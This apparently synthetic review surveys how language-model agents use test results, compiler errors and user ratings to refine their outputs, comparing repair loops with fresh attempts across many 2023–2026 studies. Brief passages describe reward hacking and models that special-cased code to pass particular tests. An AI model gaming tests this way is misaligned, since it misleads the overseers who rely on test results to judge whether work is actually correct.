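# Test Results and User Ratings as Feedback for Language-Model Agents: When Repeated Refinement Improves Outputs

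## What feedback do agents get, and what can be done with it?

A language-model agent is a program that works toward a goal by letting a large language model, a system that produces text, choose a series of actions. The model writes a command, such as one to edit a file or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as text, which is added to the model's input for the next command. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses this cycle to distinguish an agent, which runs a model in a loop with tools and memory, from a model that answers a single request.

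The text an agent gets back often shows whether its work went well. For example, it may be a crash report, a failed test result or a customer's complaint about a wrong answer. Developers can put this feedback into the model's prompt and have it try again, or use it to train the model so that it does better on other tasks later. Both approaches predate today's agents. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) catalogued dozens of methods of each sort.

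### Verdicts from machines and from people

Much of the research concerns agents that write code, because a computer can run the code and check what happens. The information returned from the run is called execution feedback. The most common form is the result of a unit test, a short program that calls a piece of code with a known input and compares the output with the expected one. For example, a test of a sorting function might supply 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. According to *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), the result can be only a pass or fail, or it can include the details of each failure.

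Some code never reaches a test. A compiler, which translates source code into runnable form, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language and prints an error message. Other code compiles and then crashes, which produces a runtime error, usually with a trace of the function calls in progress. Some environments return only a success flag, a yes or no. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the feedback agents get in different settings: agents that type commands into a terminal get printed output and an exit code (a number that marks success or failure), agents that operate a graphical interface get changes on the screen, and agents that repair software get test verdicts.

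People also give explicit feedback through ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a star score. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer interprets as a verdict, such as keeping an edit or rephrasing a question. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts follow-up messages in chats into praise and four kinds of dissatisfaction: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains how to fix it, or asks for missing information.

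| Signal | Source of the verdict | Information about the cause | Delay | Cost | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-test results | Tests written by a person or a model | From pass or fail up to the input, expected output and actual output | Seconds to minutes | Cheap to run, expensive to write well | Tests miss a bug or reject a correct solution |
| Compiler errors | The compiler | Usually the line and the broken rule | Seconds | Almost nothing | Clean compilation is no evidence that the program does its job |
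| Runtime errors | The running program | The place of the crash, which may be far from the mistake | Seconds to minutes | Computing time and a safe place to run code | No error appears when a program runs smoothly to a wrong answer |
| Binary success flag | A checking script or a person | None | Usually the end of the task | Low once a checker exists | The checker accepts unfinished work or misses a valid solution |
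| Explicit ratings | The user | Little, unless a comment comes with the rating | When the user gets round to it, often never | Some effort from the user | Users approve wrong answers and reject right ones |
| Implicit reactions | The user's behaviour, as a script or a second model interprets it | Anything from nothing to an exact correction | Seconds to hours | No extra effort from the user, some computing | The interpretation is mistaken, or the user's complaint is |

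### Knowing that something failed and knowing why

Wang and colleagues distinguish evaluative signals, which only score an action, from directive signals, which also indicate what to change. A passing test and a user's "thanks, looks good" are purely evaluative. An error trace that points to a particular line is partly directive, and so is the complaint "you should have checked the file first".

Among machine signals, compiler messages give the most direct guidance on what to fix. *PROBE* (2026), a test of code generation across programming languages, found that feedback raised the share of tasks solved by about five percentage points on average. Compilation errors fell more than crashes, timeouts or wrong outputs did, probably because a missing import is easy to repair once the message identifies it, while a wrong output could come from many different mistakes in the logic.

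Telling a model only that its answer failed can be of little use. In *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five models attempted 30 tasks that required specialist knowledge, each graded against a list of criteria. For the criteria that a model's first answer failed, the study measured how many its best later answer met. Models that started afresh repaired 36.5% of them, while models that saw their earlier answers and the verdict "failed" repaired 34.4%. With a written critique from a model that did not know the criteria, the figure was 36.8%. When the critic did know the criteria, it was 73.8%. A written critique therefore made little difference unless it contained something that the model lacked.

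Models differ in what they need from feedback. On two sets of coding problems, Yen and colleagues found that a bare "failed" changed the results of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points compared with the same number of fresh attempts. The same feedback raised the results of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 by 17 to 26 points. Their explanation is that Sonnet can work out why its code failed once it is told that it failed.

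Comments from users can be as useful as error messages. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers, such as a reversed condition or a swapped name, and asked two models to improve the answers with and without a comment from a simulated user. The simulated user explained how to fix the error, identified the error, or said only that the answer was wrong. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with comments and 86.3% without them, while the smaller one fixed 77.9% with comments and 42.7% without. Real complaints from chat logs produced gains of 19 and 27 points. The planted errors are better evidence because the automatic judge of whether a fix had worked agreed closely with human checkers on them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), whereas kappa was only 0.24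 on the real complaints.

### Why neither sort of verdict is the truth

The true outcome is whether the task was done. An experimenter may know this, but the agent and the user often do not. Every signal in the table is a stand-in for the true outcome.

Chen and colleagues rank the stand-ins by reliability. Formal proof checkers come first, then tests and other execution feedback, then learned judges, and last the model's own opinion of its work, the only guide in unaided self-correction. Their reservation about tests is that a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. The reverse happens as well. When engineers working for OpenAI audited 138 problems from a well-known coding benchmark that one of its models had failed to solve consistently, they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description of 59.4%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier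 coding capabilities* (2026). In one case the tests imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a perfectly good repair failed unless its author happened to guess the name. (These were problems picked for being hard to solve, so the rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower.)

The ranking doesn't include an ordinary user's reaction, which is hard to place. Unlike a test suite, a user can tell whether the output is what she wanted, but she may not notice a bug, and most of the time she gives no verdict. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations. It labelled 82% as expressing no view of the previous answer, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' messages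 at later turns. The two results conflict less than they seem to, since Liu and colleagues count every rephrased request as negative feedback, but the measured amount of implicit feedback still depends a good deal on who is counting and how. Automatic counting also adds errors. In Liu and colleagues' harder test, GPT-4o-mini correctly labelled only 55% of messages as positive, negative or neither.

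Some user feedback is clear but misleading. Liu and colleagues found users praising a chatbot for complying with improper requests, and Peng and colleagues found users complaining when a chatbot had rightly refused one. Other complaints are fair but apply only to the person making them, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it is not vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints on this basis, and it judged that 47.9% would apply to every user who asked the same question. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites earlier work that found thumbs ratings and short replies noisy, sparse and mostly limited to crude acceptance or rejection.

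### Trying again and training

In a refinement loop, the model produces an answer, receives feedback in its prompt, and revises the answer. This cycle repeats, and each pass is called a round. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, stay fixed throughout, so anyone who can send a prompt can run the loop, and a detailed error message can go into the prompt unchanged. Because the weights don't change, improvements don't carry over to later tasks, although some agents save notes to include in later prompts.

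Training changes the model's weights, so the gains carry over to new tasks. It requires access to the weights, many examples and, in the usual methods, numerical feedback. In 2023, Pan and colleagues identified this last requirement as a practical obstacle to training on feedback. An error message, for example, first has to become a score or something else that an optimiser can use.

In such training, the policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. The reward is the number that training is meant to increase. A policy gradient method lets the policy act with some randomness, records the reward for each action, and adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely.

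Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a small example from Cursor, a code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit. Suppose that the editor should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The reward is then 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

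0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%.

Suggestions might appear in 50 of 100 similar situations. If programmers accept 40% of them, the total reward is 20 × 0.75 − 30 × 0.25 = 7.5, and the update makes suggestions more likely in such situations. If programmers accept only 10%, the total is −7.5, and the update makes showing nothing more likely. The model doesn't need the acceptance rate as an input. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of the suggestion. The model trained with it made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

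The calculation works only if the recorded actions come from the current policy, so developers need new records after each update. They can get these by running more programs if the feedback comes from tests, but if it comes from users, they have to release the new version and wait. Jackson and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 hours for each cycle. For Cursor's coding agent, which does longer pieces of work, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users' reactions arrive within an hour and that a full cycle takes about five hours.

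The same method trains a model on execution feedback when a test result replaces acceptance as the score, for example 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In both cases training raises the score, and a model can raise it without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is known as reward hacking.

### What to ask of a claimed improvement

The usual measure of success is the pass rate, the share of tasks solved. It means little unless the reader also knows how many attempts were allowed and which tests decided whether a task was solved. An agent may see the results of visible tests while it works, while hidden tests are kept back to score its final answer. In the benchmark that OpenAI audited, the model gets a description of a bug and the code that contains it, but never sees the hidden tests that decide whether its repair is correct.

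Suppose a developer reports that an agent solves 40% of its tasks on the first attempt and 80% after five rounds of feedback. The whole procedure is better than a single attempt, but the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback. If the agent had a 40% chance of solving every task, five independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, which is well above the 80% reached with feedback. If it instead always solved the same 40% of tasks and never solved the rest without feedback, five independent attempts would still solve only 40%, and the whole gain would be due to the feedback. The first-attempt average is 40% in both cases, so telling them apart requires running the independent attempts.

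Yen and colleagues base their measure on this comparison. Pass@K is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in K independent attempts from the original prompt, and Seq@K is the share it solves within K attempts when it gets feedback after each failure. The two methods don't use exactly the same amount of compute for the same K, because each revision's prompt includes the earlier attempts, although a loop that succeeds early also stops early.

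In *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026), small models received compiler errors and unit-test feedback, then were evaluated on a separate validation set they had not seen. Most gained 3 to 4 points on that set, so some of the improvement was real. But for the Llama and Gemma models, the gain on the unit tests alone differed considerably from the gain with the validation set included, and some of their programs seemed to contain special cases written to satisfy particular tests.

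An experiment can show that feedback helps on two of these comparisons and leave the third open. In one of the experiments by Yen and colleagues on specialist knowledge, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 solved none of the tasks on its first attempt but half of them within five attempts when given feedback. Five fresh attempts without feedback solved at most about 14% of the tasks for any model they tried. Feedback clearly beat both a single attempt and resampling. However, the critic that wrote the feedback could see the criteria used to grade the final answers, so the experiment cannot show how well the revised answers would have met requirements that the critic did not know about.

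## How does a failed test become a better program?

A refinement loop for code is a short piece of ordinary software wrapped around a language model. It needs a task description, a model, some tests and a limit on the number of rounds. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, ran a typical version:

1. Send the model the task description and ask for a program.
2. Run the program against the tests in a sandbox, an isolated process where faulty code can do little damage. Cut off any test that takes longer than 15 seconds.
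3. If every test passes, return the program and stop.
4. If the model has used up its repair rounds (four in this case), record a failure and stop.
5. Otherwise, put the task description, the latest program and its error message into a new prompt, ask for a corrected program, and go back to step 2.

The program after round i is cᵢ = M(p, cᵢ₋₁, eᵢ₋₁), where M is the model, p the problem, cᵢ₋₁ the previous program and eᵢ₋₁ the error it produced. The prompt leaves out all earlier attempts. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) instead includes every earlier program and error message in the prompt. It allows ten attempts because, in a trial run, the success rate stopped rising after the eighth.

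The loop depends on the check in step 3. When McAndrews (2026) removed this check in *Feedback Over Form* and let small models keep revising programs that already passed, every extra round broke at least as many programs as it fixed.

### One repair from start to finish

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model's first attempt is:

```python
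def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the item halfway along. There are two tests:

```python
assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5
```

Python counts positions from 0. The first list has three items, so the function returns the one at position 1, which is 2, and the test passes. The second list has four items, so the function returns the one at position 2, which is 3. The median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two, here 2.5, and the test fails. The loop then builds this prompt:

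```text
Task: Write a Python function median(xs) that returns the
median of a list of numbers.

Previous program:
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]

Test results:
median([3, 1, 2]): passed
median([1, 2, 3, 4]): failed, expected 2.5, got 3

Correct the function. Return only the code.
```

Nothing in the test results mentions lists of even length, and there is no line number, because no line crashed. To repair the program, the model has to work out that 2.5 is the average of 2 and 3 and that the code can only ever return a single item from the list. A good second attempt is:

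```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    n = len(xs)
    mid = n // 2
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return xs[mid]
    return (xs[mid - 1] + xs[mid]) / 2
```

For [1, 2, 3, 4], mid is 2, and the function returns (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5. Both tests pass, so the loop stops after one repair round. The function still crashes on an empty list, which neither test covers. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of agents built around code, warns that a passed test can make an agent overconfident.

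### Three loops from 2023

Three papers from March and April 2023 made this kind of loop popular. They differ mainly in where the feedback comes from.

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it for up to four rounds, using a separate prompt for each job and no outside signal. The critique prompt included examples of feedback that identified a specific problem and proposed a specific remedy. In one case, the model had written a program that added up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. It criticised the loop as slow, suggested the formula N(N+1)/2 and used the formula in its revision.

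Across seven tasks, the revised answers scored about 20 points higher on average, but the gains varied widely. They were largest where a judge chose between two pieces of writing. For example, GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. When the task was to speed up slow programs, GPT-4's success rate rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. On maths problems, none of the three main models gained more than 0.2 points, because the critique seldom identified a mistake. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to at least 5 points.

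Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases in which revision had failed. The critique put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. Only 6% had a good critique followed by a bad edit. The models of the time often could not work out what needed repairing, though they could follow repair instructions fairly well.

Test results can give a model some of the information it lacks when it revises a program. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the model received the results of running its code. The experiments compared a bare statement that the program was wrong, the unit-test results, and the test results plus the model's own line-by-line explanation of the program. Programmers call this kind of explanation rubber duck debugging, after the practice of explaining code to a rubber duck to find a bug. The model had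 up to ten rounds to fix a program, but most successful repairs took no more than three.

One task was to translate programs from C++ to Python, with ten tests for each program. GPT-4 got 77.3% right on its first attempt. This rose to 80.9% when it was told only that a translation was wrong, 88.8% when it saw the test results, and 90.4% when an explanation was added to the results. When it had to judge its own translations without running them, it reached at most 78.4%. The same tests were used for both feedback and scoring. On MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, the model saw only one of the three tests for each problem, and the other two were hidden until the final scoring. Test results still raised GPT-4's pass rate from 72.8% to 80.6%, so the benefit was not limited to the visible tests.

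The third task, writing database queries in SQL, came with no tests. The model could run its query and look at the resulting table, but it had to decide for itself whether this answered the question. OpenAI's Codex improved from 81.3% to 84.1% when it explained its queries, and the other three models gained about one point or less. Many of the successful repairs in all three tasks were small, such as adding a missing condition to a query or correcting the order of a function's arguments.

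In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the agent received much less informative feedback, often only whether it had succeeded. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a short note on what had gone wrong and what to do differently. The agent then restarted the task with up to three of these notes in its prompt.

In one experiment, an agent attempted 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, such as finding a mug and examining it under a desk lamp, and wrote itself a note after each failure. The simulator reported only whether the task was complete, so a simple rule made the agent start again if it kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. In one failed attempt, the agent picked up the mug on desk 1, then looked for a lamp on desk 2, although there was one on desk 1. It noted that it should go to desk 1 and find the lamp first, and the next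 attempt succeeded. Over 12 trials, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks. An agent that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven trials.

The notes didn't help the agent find and buy products on a simulated shopping site in response to 100 customer requests. They contained no useful ideas for rewording a failed search, and Shinn and colleagues ended the experiment after four trials with no sign of improvement. Their explanation is that the household simulator shows the agent which actions are possible, so it can try them in turn, whereas after a failed search on the shopping site, it has to think of different search words.

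For programming tasks, the agent wrote up to six tests of its own and used their results as feedback. GPT-4's pass rate rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the agent's tests. Among the programs that passed these tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and a wrong program that passes ends the refinement too early. This can't be the whole explanation, because accepting a wrong first attempt leaves the score unchanged. The score probably fell because the model also revised correct programs and broke some of them. Of the MBPP programs that failed the agent's tests, 59% were correct.

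Even so, the notes were of no use without tests. On the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt. With tests but no notes it also solved 60%, with notes but no tests 52%, and with both 68%. (With 50 problems, 8 points is only four problems.)

Newer models still need outside feedback. *Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) applied the prompts from Self-Refine and Reflexion to newer models without any outside signal, on word and number puzzles, chess problems and competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1's average accuracy fell from 69% to 61% with one round of Self-Refine, and from 69% to 55% with one round of Reflexion. GPT-4o gained 2 points from Self-Refine and nothing from Reflexion.

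### Seven newer models

Arimbur's study tested models from 2024 and 2025 in a plain loop with error messages and no notes. Each model got a first attempt and up to four repair rounds on each of the 164 HumanEval problems and 257 problems from a cleaned-up version of MBPP. The table shows the share of problems solved by the end of each stage.

| Model | HumanEval: first attempt | After 1 round | After 2 | After 4 | MBPP: first attempt | After 1 round | After 2 | After 4 |
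|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 55.6% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 89.6% | 90.9% | 93.3% | 67.7% | 86.4% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 84.8% | 87.2% | 89.6% | 65.4% | 77.4% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 91.5% | 92.7% | 93.9% | 72.0% | 85.6% | 88.7% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 70.8% | 81.7% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
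| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 63.8% | 86.8% | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 90.2% | 66.5% | 85.2% | 89.1% | 92.2% |

Every model improved on both sets, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. The first round produced the largest gain, and the first two produced at least three quarters of the total. The share of failures that models could fix varied widely. On HumanEval, Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 72.7% of the programs it had got wrong, while the smallest Llama repaired 29.6%.

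The models saw errors from the same tests that decided whether a problem was solved, so the table measures how often a model can pass tests after seeing how it failed them. A program with a special case for each failing test would count as a solution.

This may also help explain why the gains on MBPP were so large. The first prompt contained only the function's signature (its name and arguments) and MBPP's short description of the task. A Python error report usually quotes the line that failed, so the first failure can reveal what sort of output the test expects. If so, some of the repairs corrected a misunderstanding that a fuller description would have prevented. In the 2023 experiment, where the first prompt included one test and two were hidden, test results raised MBPP scores by 5 to 8 points. The models and problems were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

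Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 17.1 points on HumanEval, the largest of the seven, is partly due to a technical fault. The model mixed its reasoning into its answers, and the software that extracted the code sometimes picked up the wrong text. Qwen3 had the same problem when Arimbur switched on its reasoning mode. Its first-attempt score fell from 87.8% to 75.0%, and its gain from repair rose from 4.9 to 14.0 points, but its final score of 89.0% was lower than with reasoning mode off. A large gain can therefore result from an avoidably low first-attempt score.

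HumanEval and MBPP are easy by current standards. Arimbur also ran four of the models on 50 competition problems, where the loop added between 2 points (one extra problem) and 16 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most, going from zero problems solved to eight, though some of its initial failures were again due to the required input and output format.

The wording of the repair prompt also made a difference. In the main experiment, the prompt included the error and asked for a corrected function. In a separate test of two repair rounds, Arimbur asked the models to work out what the error meant, what had caused it and how to fix it before writing any code. Llama 3.3 70B then gained 12.2 points instead of 6.7, Qwen3 gained 7.3 instead of 3.7, and the smallest Llama gained 11.6 instead of 9.8. Part of these differences may be noise, since the 70B model's first-attempt score, which the repair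 prompt could not affect, varied by 3 points between runs.

McAndrews tested smaller models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, that can run on a laptop. Up to three repair rounds raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 46.7% to 57.3% on HumanEval and from 59.9% to 67.0% on MBPP, averaged over five runs. As in Arimbur's study, the benchmark's tests provided both the errors used for repair and the final score.

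McAndrews mainly tested whether a more elaborate arrangement of small models would do better than this simple loop. An automated search tried different combinations of models, prompts and repair stages, some with an extra model that analysed each error before another fixed it. The best combination solved 98.2 HumanEval problems on average, against 94.0 for the simple loop, a difference of about one standard deviation. Two of the three completed searches ended up with the simple loop. Choosing a better model had a far larger effect. A 3-billion-parameter model specialised for code solved 81.5% of the problems in one attempt, more than any arrangement of the general-purpose models, and the loop raised this to 85.1%.

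### Which errors can a model fix?

If the first median program had contained the line `xs = sorted(x)`, Python would have stopped and reported the line number and that the name `x` is not defined, making the repair obvious. The actual failure, a result of 3 instead of 2.5, doesn't identify the mistake in the code. Python's plain `assert` statement gives even less information than the prompt in the example did, because its error report quotes the failed test but not the value the function returned.

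Three of the 2026 studies counted repairs by type of error, and all three found that wrong outputs are harder to fix than most errors that produce an explicit message.

| Error | Arimbur | McAndrews | Zhang and Kothari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | About 77% | 25–67% | Not separate |
| Invalid syntax | About 66% | 40–100%, few cases | 88% of Java compiler errors |
| Crash while running | Not given | 22–67% for type errors | 83% in Python, 24% in Java |
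| Wrong output | About 45% on HumanEval, 63% on MBPP | 4–35% | 34% in Python, 35% in Java |
| Too slow | Not given | Not given | 19% in Python, 21% in Java |

The columns are not directly comparable. McAndrews gives ranges across several arrangements of small models. Zhang and Kothari count an error as fixed if the next program passes more tests than the last, even if it still fails some. They also used much harder problems. From 450 problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site, they chose the 32 that their four models had failed most often. The low figure for Java crashes is based on 17 cases, ten of them from one model that fixed none.

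When a program produced a wrong output in Zhang and Kothari's loop, the feedback gave the input, the expected output and the actual output. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which are trained to reason at length before answering, fixed 52% to 60% of wrong outputs, while two models without such training fixed 24% to 31%. On one problem, o4-mini's program had to find the minimum cost of making all the numbers in a list equal, but it tried too few candidate values. The program returned 122 instead of 118 on the first failing test, so o4-mini added some candidates. After a second failure, o4-mini added more, and the third program passed every test.

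When a program ran out of time, the feedback was much vaguer. The prompt included only a statement that the program had exceeded the time limit and an instruction to use a faster algorithm, with no hint of which part was slow or what to replace it with. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 submitted ten programs in a row that were too slow, even though each passed more than 99% of the test cases.

A precise error message doesn't guarantee a repair either. Of the seven HumanEval problems that no arrangement in McAndrews's study solved, two failed because of an undefined name. The small models kept using the same nonexistent identifier, even though the error message included it every time.

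The same division between easy and hard errors appears in answer set programming (ASP), where the programmer states rules and constraints and a separate program, the solver, finds solutions that satisfy them. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026), models translated logic puzzles, planning problems and other reasoning tasks into answer set programs. Each model received the solver's output and could then revise its program or accept the result. Accuracy averaged over five models was 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% with them. The loop never had access to the right answers, so this gain, unlike those in the previous table, cannot come from fitting programs to the tests that score them.

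Ishay and Lee counted the errors left in the final programs on three sets of puzzles, for the four models trained to reason. Revision cut the number of programs with invalid syntax from 360 to 18. The number that ran but produced a wrong solution rose slightly, from 117 to 127, and the number for which the solver found no solution fell only from 116 to 104. Some of the programs with repaired syntax presumably also had faulty logic, which showed only once they could run. A "no solution" result is especially unhelpful because it shows that some constraints contradict each other but not which ones.

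Because there were no tests, the model also had to decide when to stop. Of the solutions Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted, 5% were wrong, compared with 37% for DeepSeek V3, the weakest of the five models.

### Putting more into the message

Better feedback messages can improve the loop. *Code as Agent Harness* recommends treating failures differently, for example by making a local edit after a compiler error and diagnosing the program's behaviour after a failed test. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested which pieces of information in a message make a difference.

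The models played 50 short text adventures. In each, a model had four attempts to submit a winning plan of up to four commands. In one game, the plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork from it. The chest was already open, so the second command was invalid. The game's standard error message reported only that this command was not allowed in the current state. A second version of the feedback quoted the invalid command and gave its position in the plan. A third version also listed up to 12 commands that would have been valid at that point, including the correct one for taking the spork from the chest.

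| Feedback after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error message | 14 of 50 games won | 8 of 50 |
| Position and text of the bad command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus a list of valid commands, as labelled fields | 36 | 29 |
| The same, plus a list of valid commands, in ordinary prose | 35 | 29 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the list of alternatives. Knowing exactly where the plan had failed helped little on its own, and whether the information came as labelled fields or prose made almost no difference. This fits Shinn and colleagues' explanation of their household and shopping results, since the household simulator also showed the agent what it could do next.

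Few programming errors allow such a list. A compiler can sometimes suggest the name the programmer probably meant, but no test can list the valid ways to rewrite a faulty median function. Ray and Goyal therefore do not claim that their method improves code repair in general. They tried Qwen on 15 HumanEval problems with one visible test each. All 15 first attempts passed that test, so the model received no feedback, even though one of the programs failed the hidden tests.

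In the text adventures, a more informative error message helped more than extra attempts did. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won 4 with the standard message, whether it had four attempts or eight. When the message listed the valid commands, Qwen won 11 games with four attempts and 12 with eight.

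## Does repairing a failed attempt beat starting again?

A refinement loop may beat a single attempt simply because it gives the model more tries. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model 378 short Python tasks. The model solved 56.6% of them on its first attempt and 68.8% after up to eight rounds of repair using test output. When Verma instead discarded each failed program and resent the original prompt, also up to eight times, the model solved 74.9%.

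The usual name for this second procedure is blind resampling. Repair looked useful beside a single attempt and harmful beside the simplest alternative.

### What a fair comparison needs

Blind resampling shows how much an extra attempt helps on its own. To find out which part of the feedback matters, an experiment also needs a placebo, in which the model sees its failed program and only the word "incorrect" before trying again. The difference in results between blind resampling and the placebo is the effect of rereading the failed program, and the difference between the placebo and real test output is the effect of the information in that output. Every condition should get the same number of attempts or, preferably, the same number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

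In principle, more detailed feedback can only help. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, explain why with information theory. Suppose that a program has 32 lines, that one of them is faulty, and that each is equally likely to be the culprit. Finding the faulty line L then takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. A pass-or-fail verdict b has two possible values, so it supplies at most one bit. The program's output y determines the verdict, and the trace τ, a record of the variables' values at each step, determines the output. It follows that

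I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ),

where I is the average number of bits that each kind of feedback supplies about L. This is a limit on what a model could learn, and a real model may learn much less. A long trace can distract it, and the failed program in the prompt can lead it back to the same mistake.

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of repair with fresh attempts in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They compared equal numbers of programs, counting both originals and repairs in the repair total. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection that includes competition problems, repair raised GPT-4's pass rate by at most 8% in relative terms, while GPT-3.5 gained slightly or not at all. Models were better at repairing programs for easier tasks, but they were also more likely to solve those tasks from scratch, so it was hard to predict which approach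 would do better.

The weak point in repair was diagnosing why a program had failed. Of the 80 explanations GPT-4 gave for 40 failed programs, 32 were obviously wrong, compared with 7 of 80 from human programmers. When GPT-4 worked from the human explanations instead of its own, the share of its repairs that passed every test rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

### Two placebo tests on small models

Verma tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models for programming, on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. After a failure, the model was allowed up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions. The table shows the share of tasks solved by the end.

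| What the retry prompt added to the task | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice that it was incorrect | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Blind resampling clearly beat the placebo for the two smaller models. For the 7B model, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Real test output did not do measurably better than the bare notice at any model size. Blind resampling also used the fewest output tokens at every size. With the smallest model, it used 63,000, compared with 129,000 for repair with test output and 345,000 when the model also wrote a diagnosis.

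Verma attributes the penalty to anchoring, a model's tendency to reproduce a failed attempt with small edits when the prompt includes it. When the model could see its previous program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Asking the model to diagnose the failure weakened the effect somewhat but used considerably more tokens.

To test whether long prompts confuse small models, Verma also tried adding solutions to two other tasks. These made no measurable difference, which suggests that the harm comes from seeing the model's own failed program. A repeat with DeepSeek-Coder, from another developer, produced the same penalty. The penalty was larger for models whose first attempts were worse. A DeepSeek model that solved 20.1% of tasks at first ended up 13.8 points lower with the placebo than with blind resampling, while Qwen's 7B model,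 which started at 70.9%, lost 1.9 points.

Part of that trend arises because weaker models have more failed tasks to retry, and so more to lose. As a share of the tasks each model retried, the loss was 14% to 18% in the four weakest of Verma's six configurations, 11% in the next and 7% in the strongest. The penalty still shrinks as models improve, but over this range it does so much less than the raw figures suggest.

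İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested harder cases, using three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The experiment kept 290 task-model pairs in which eight earlier programs had all failed the visible tests. Each pair got four more attempts under each of five conditions. A task counted as solved only if a program passed both the visible tests and a set of hidden ones.

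| What the retry prompt added to the task | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and the results of up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Results of up to six failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| Failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

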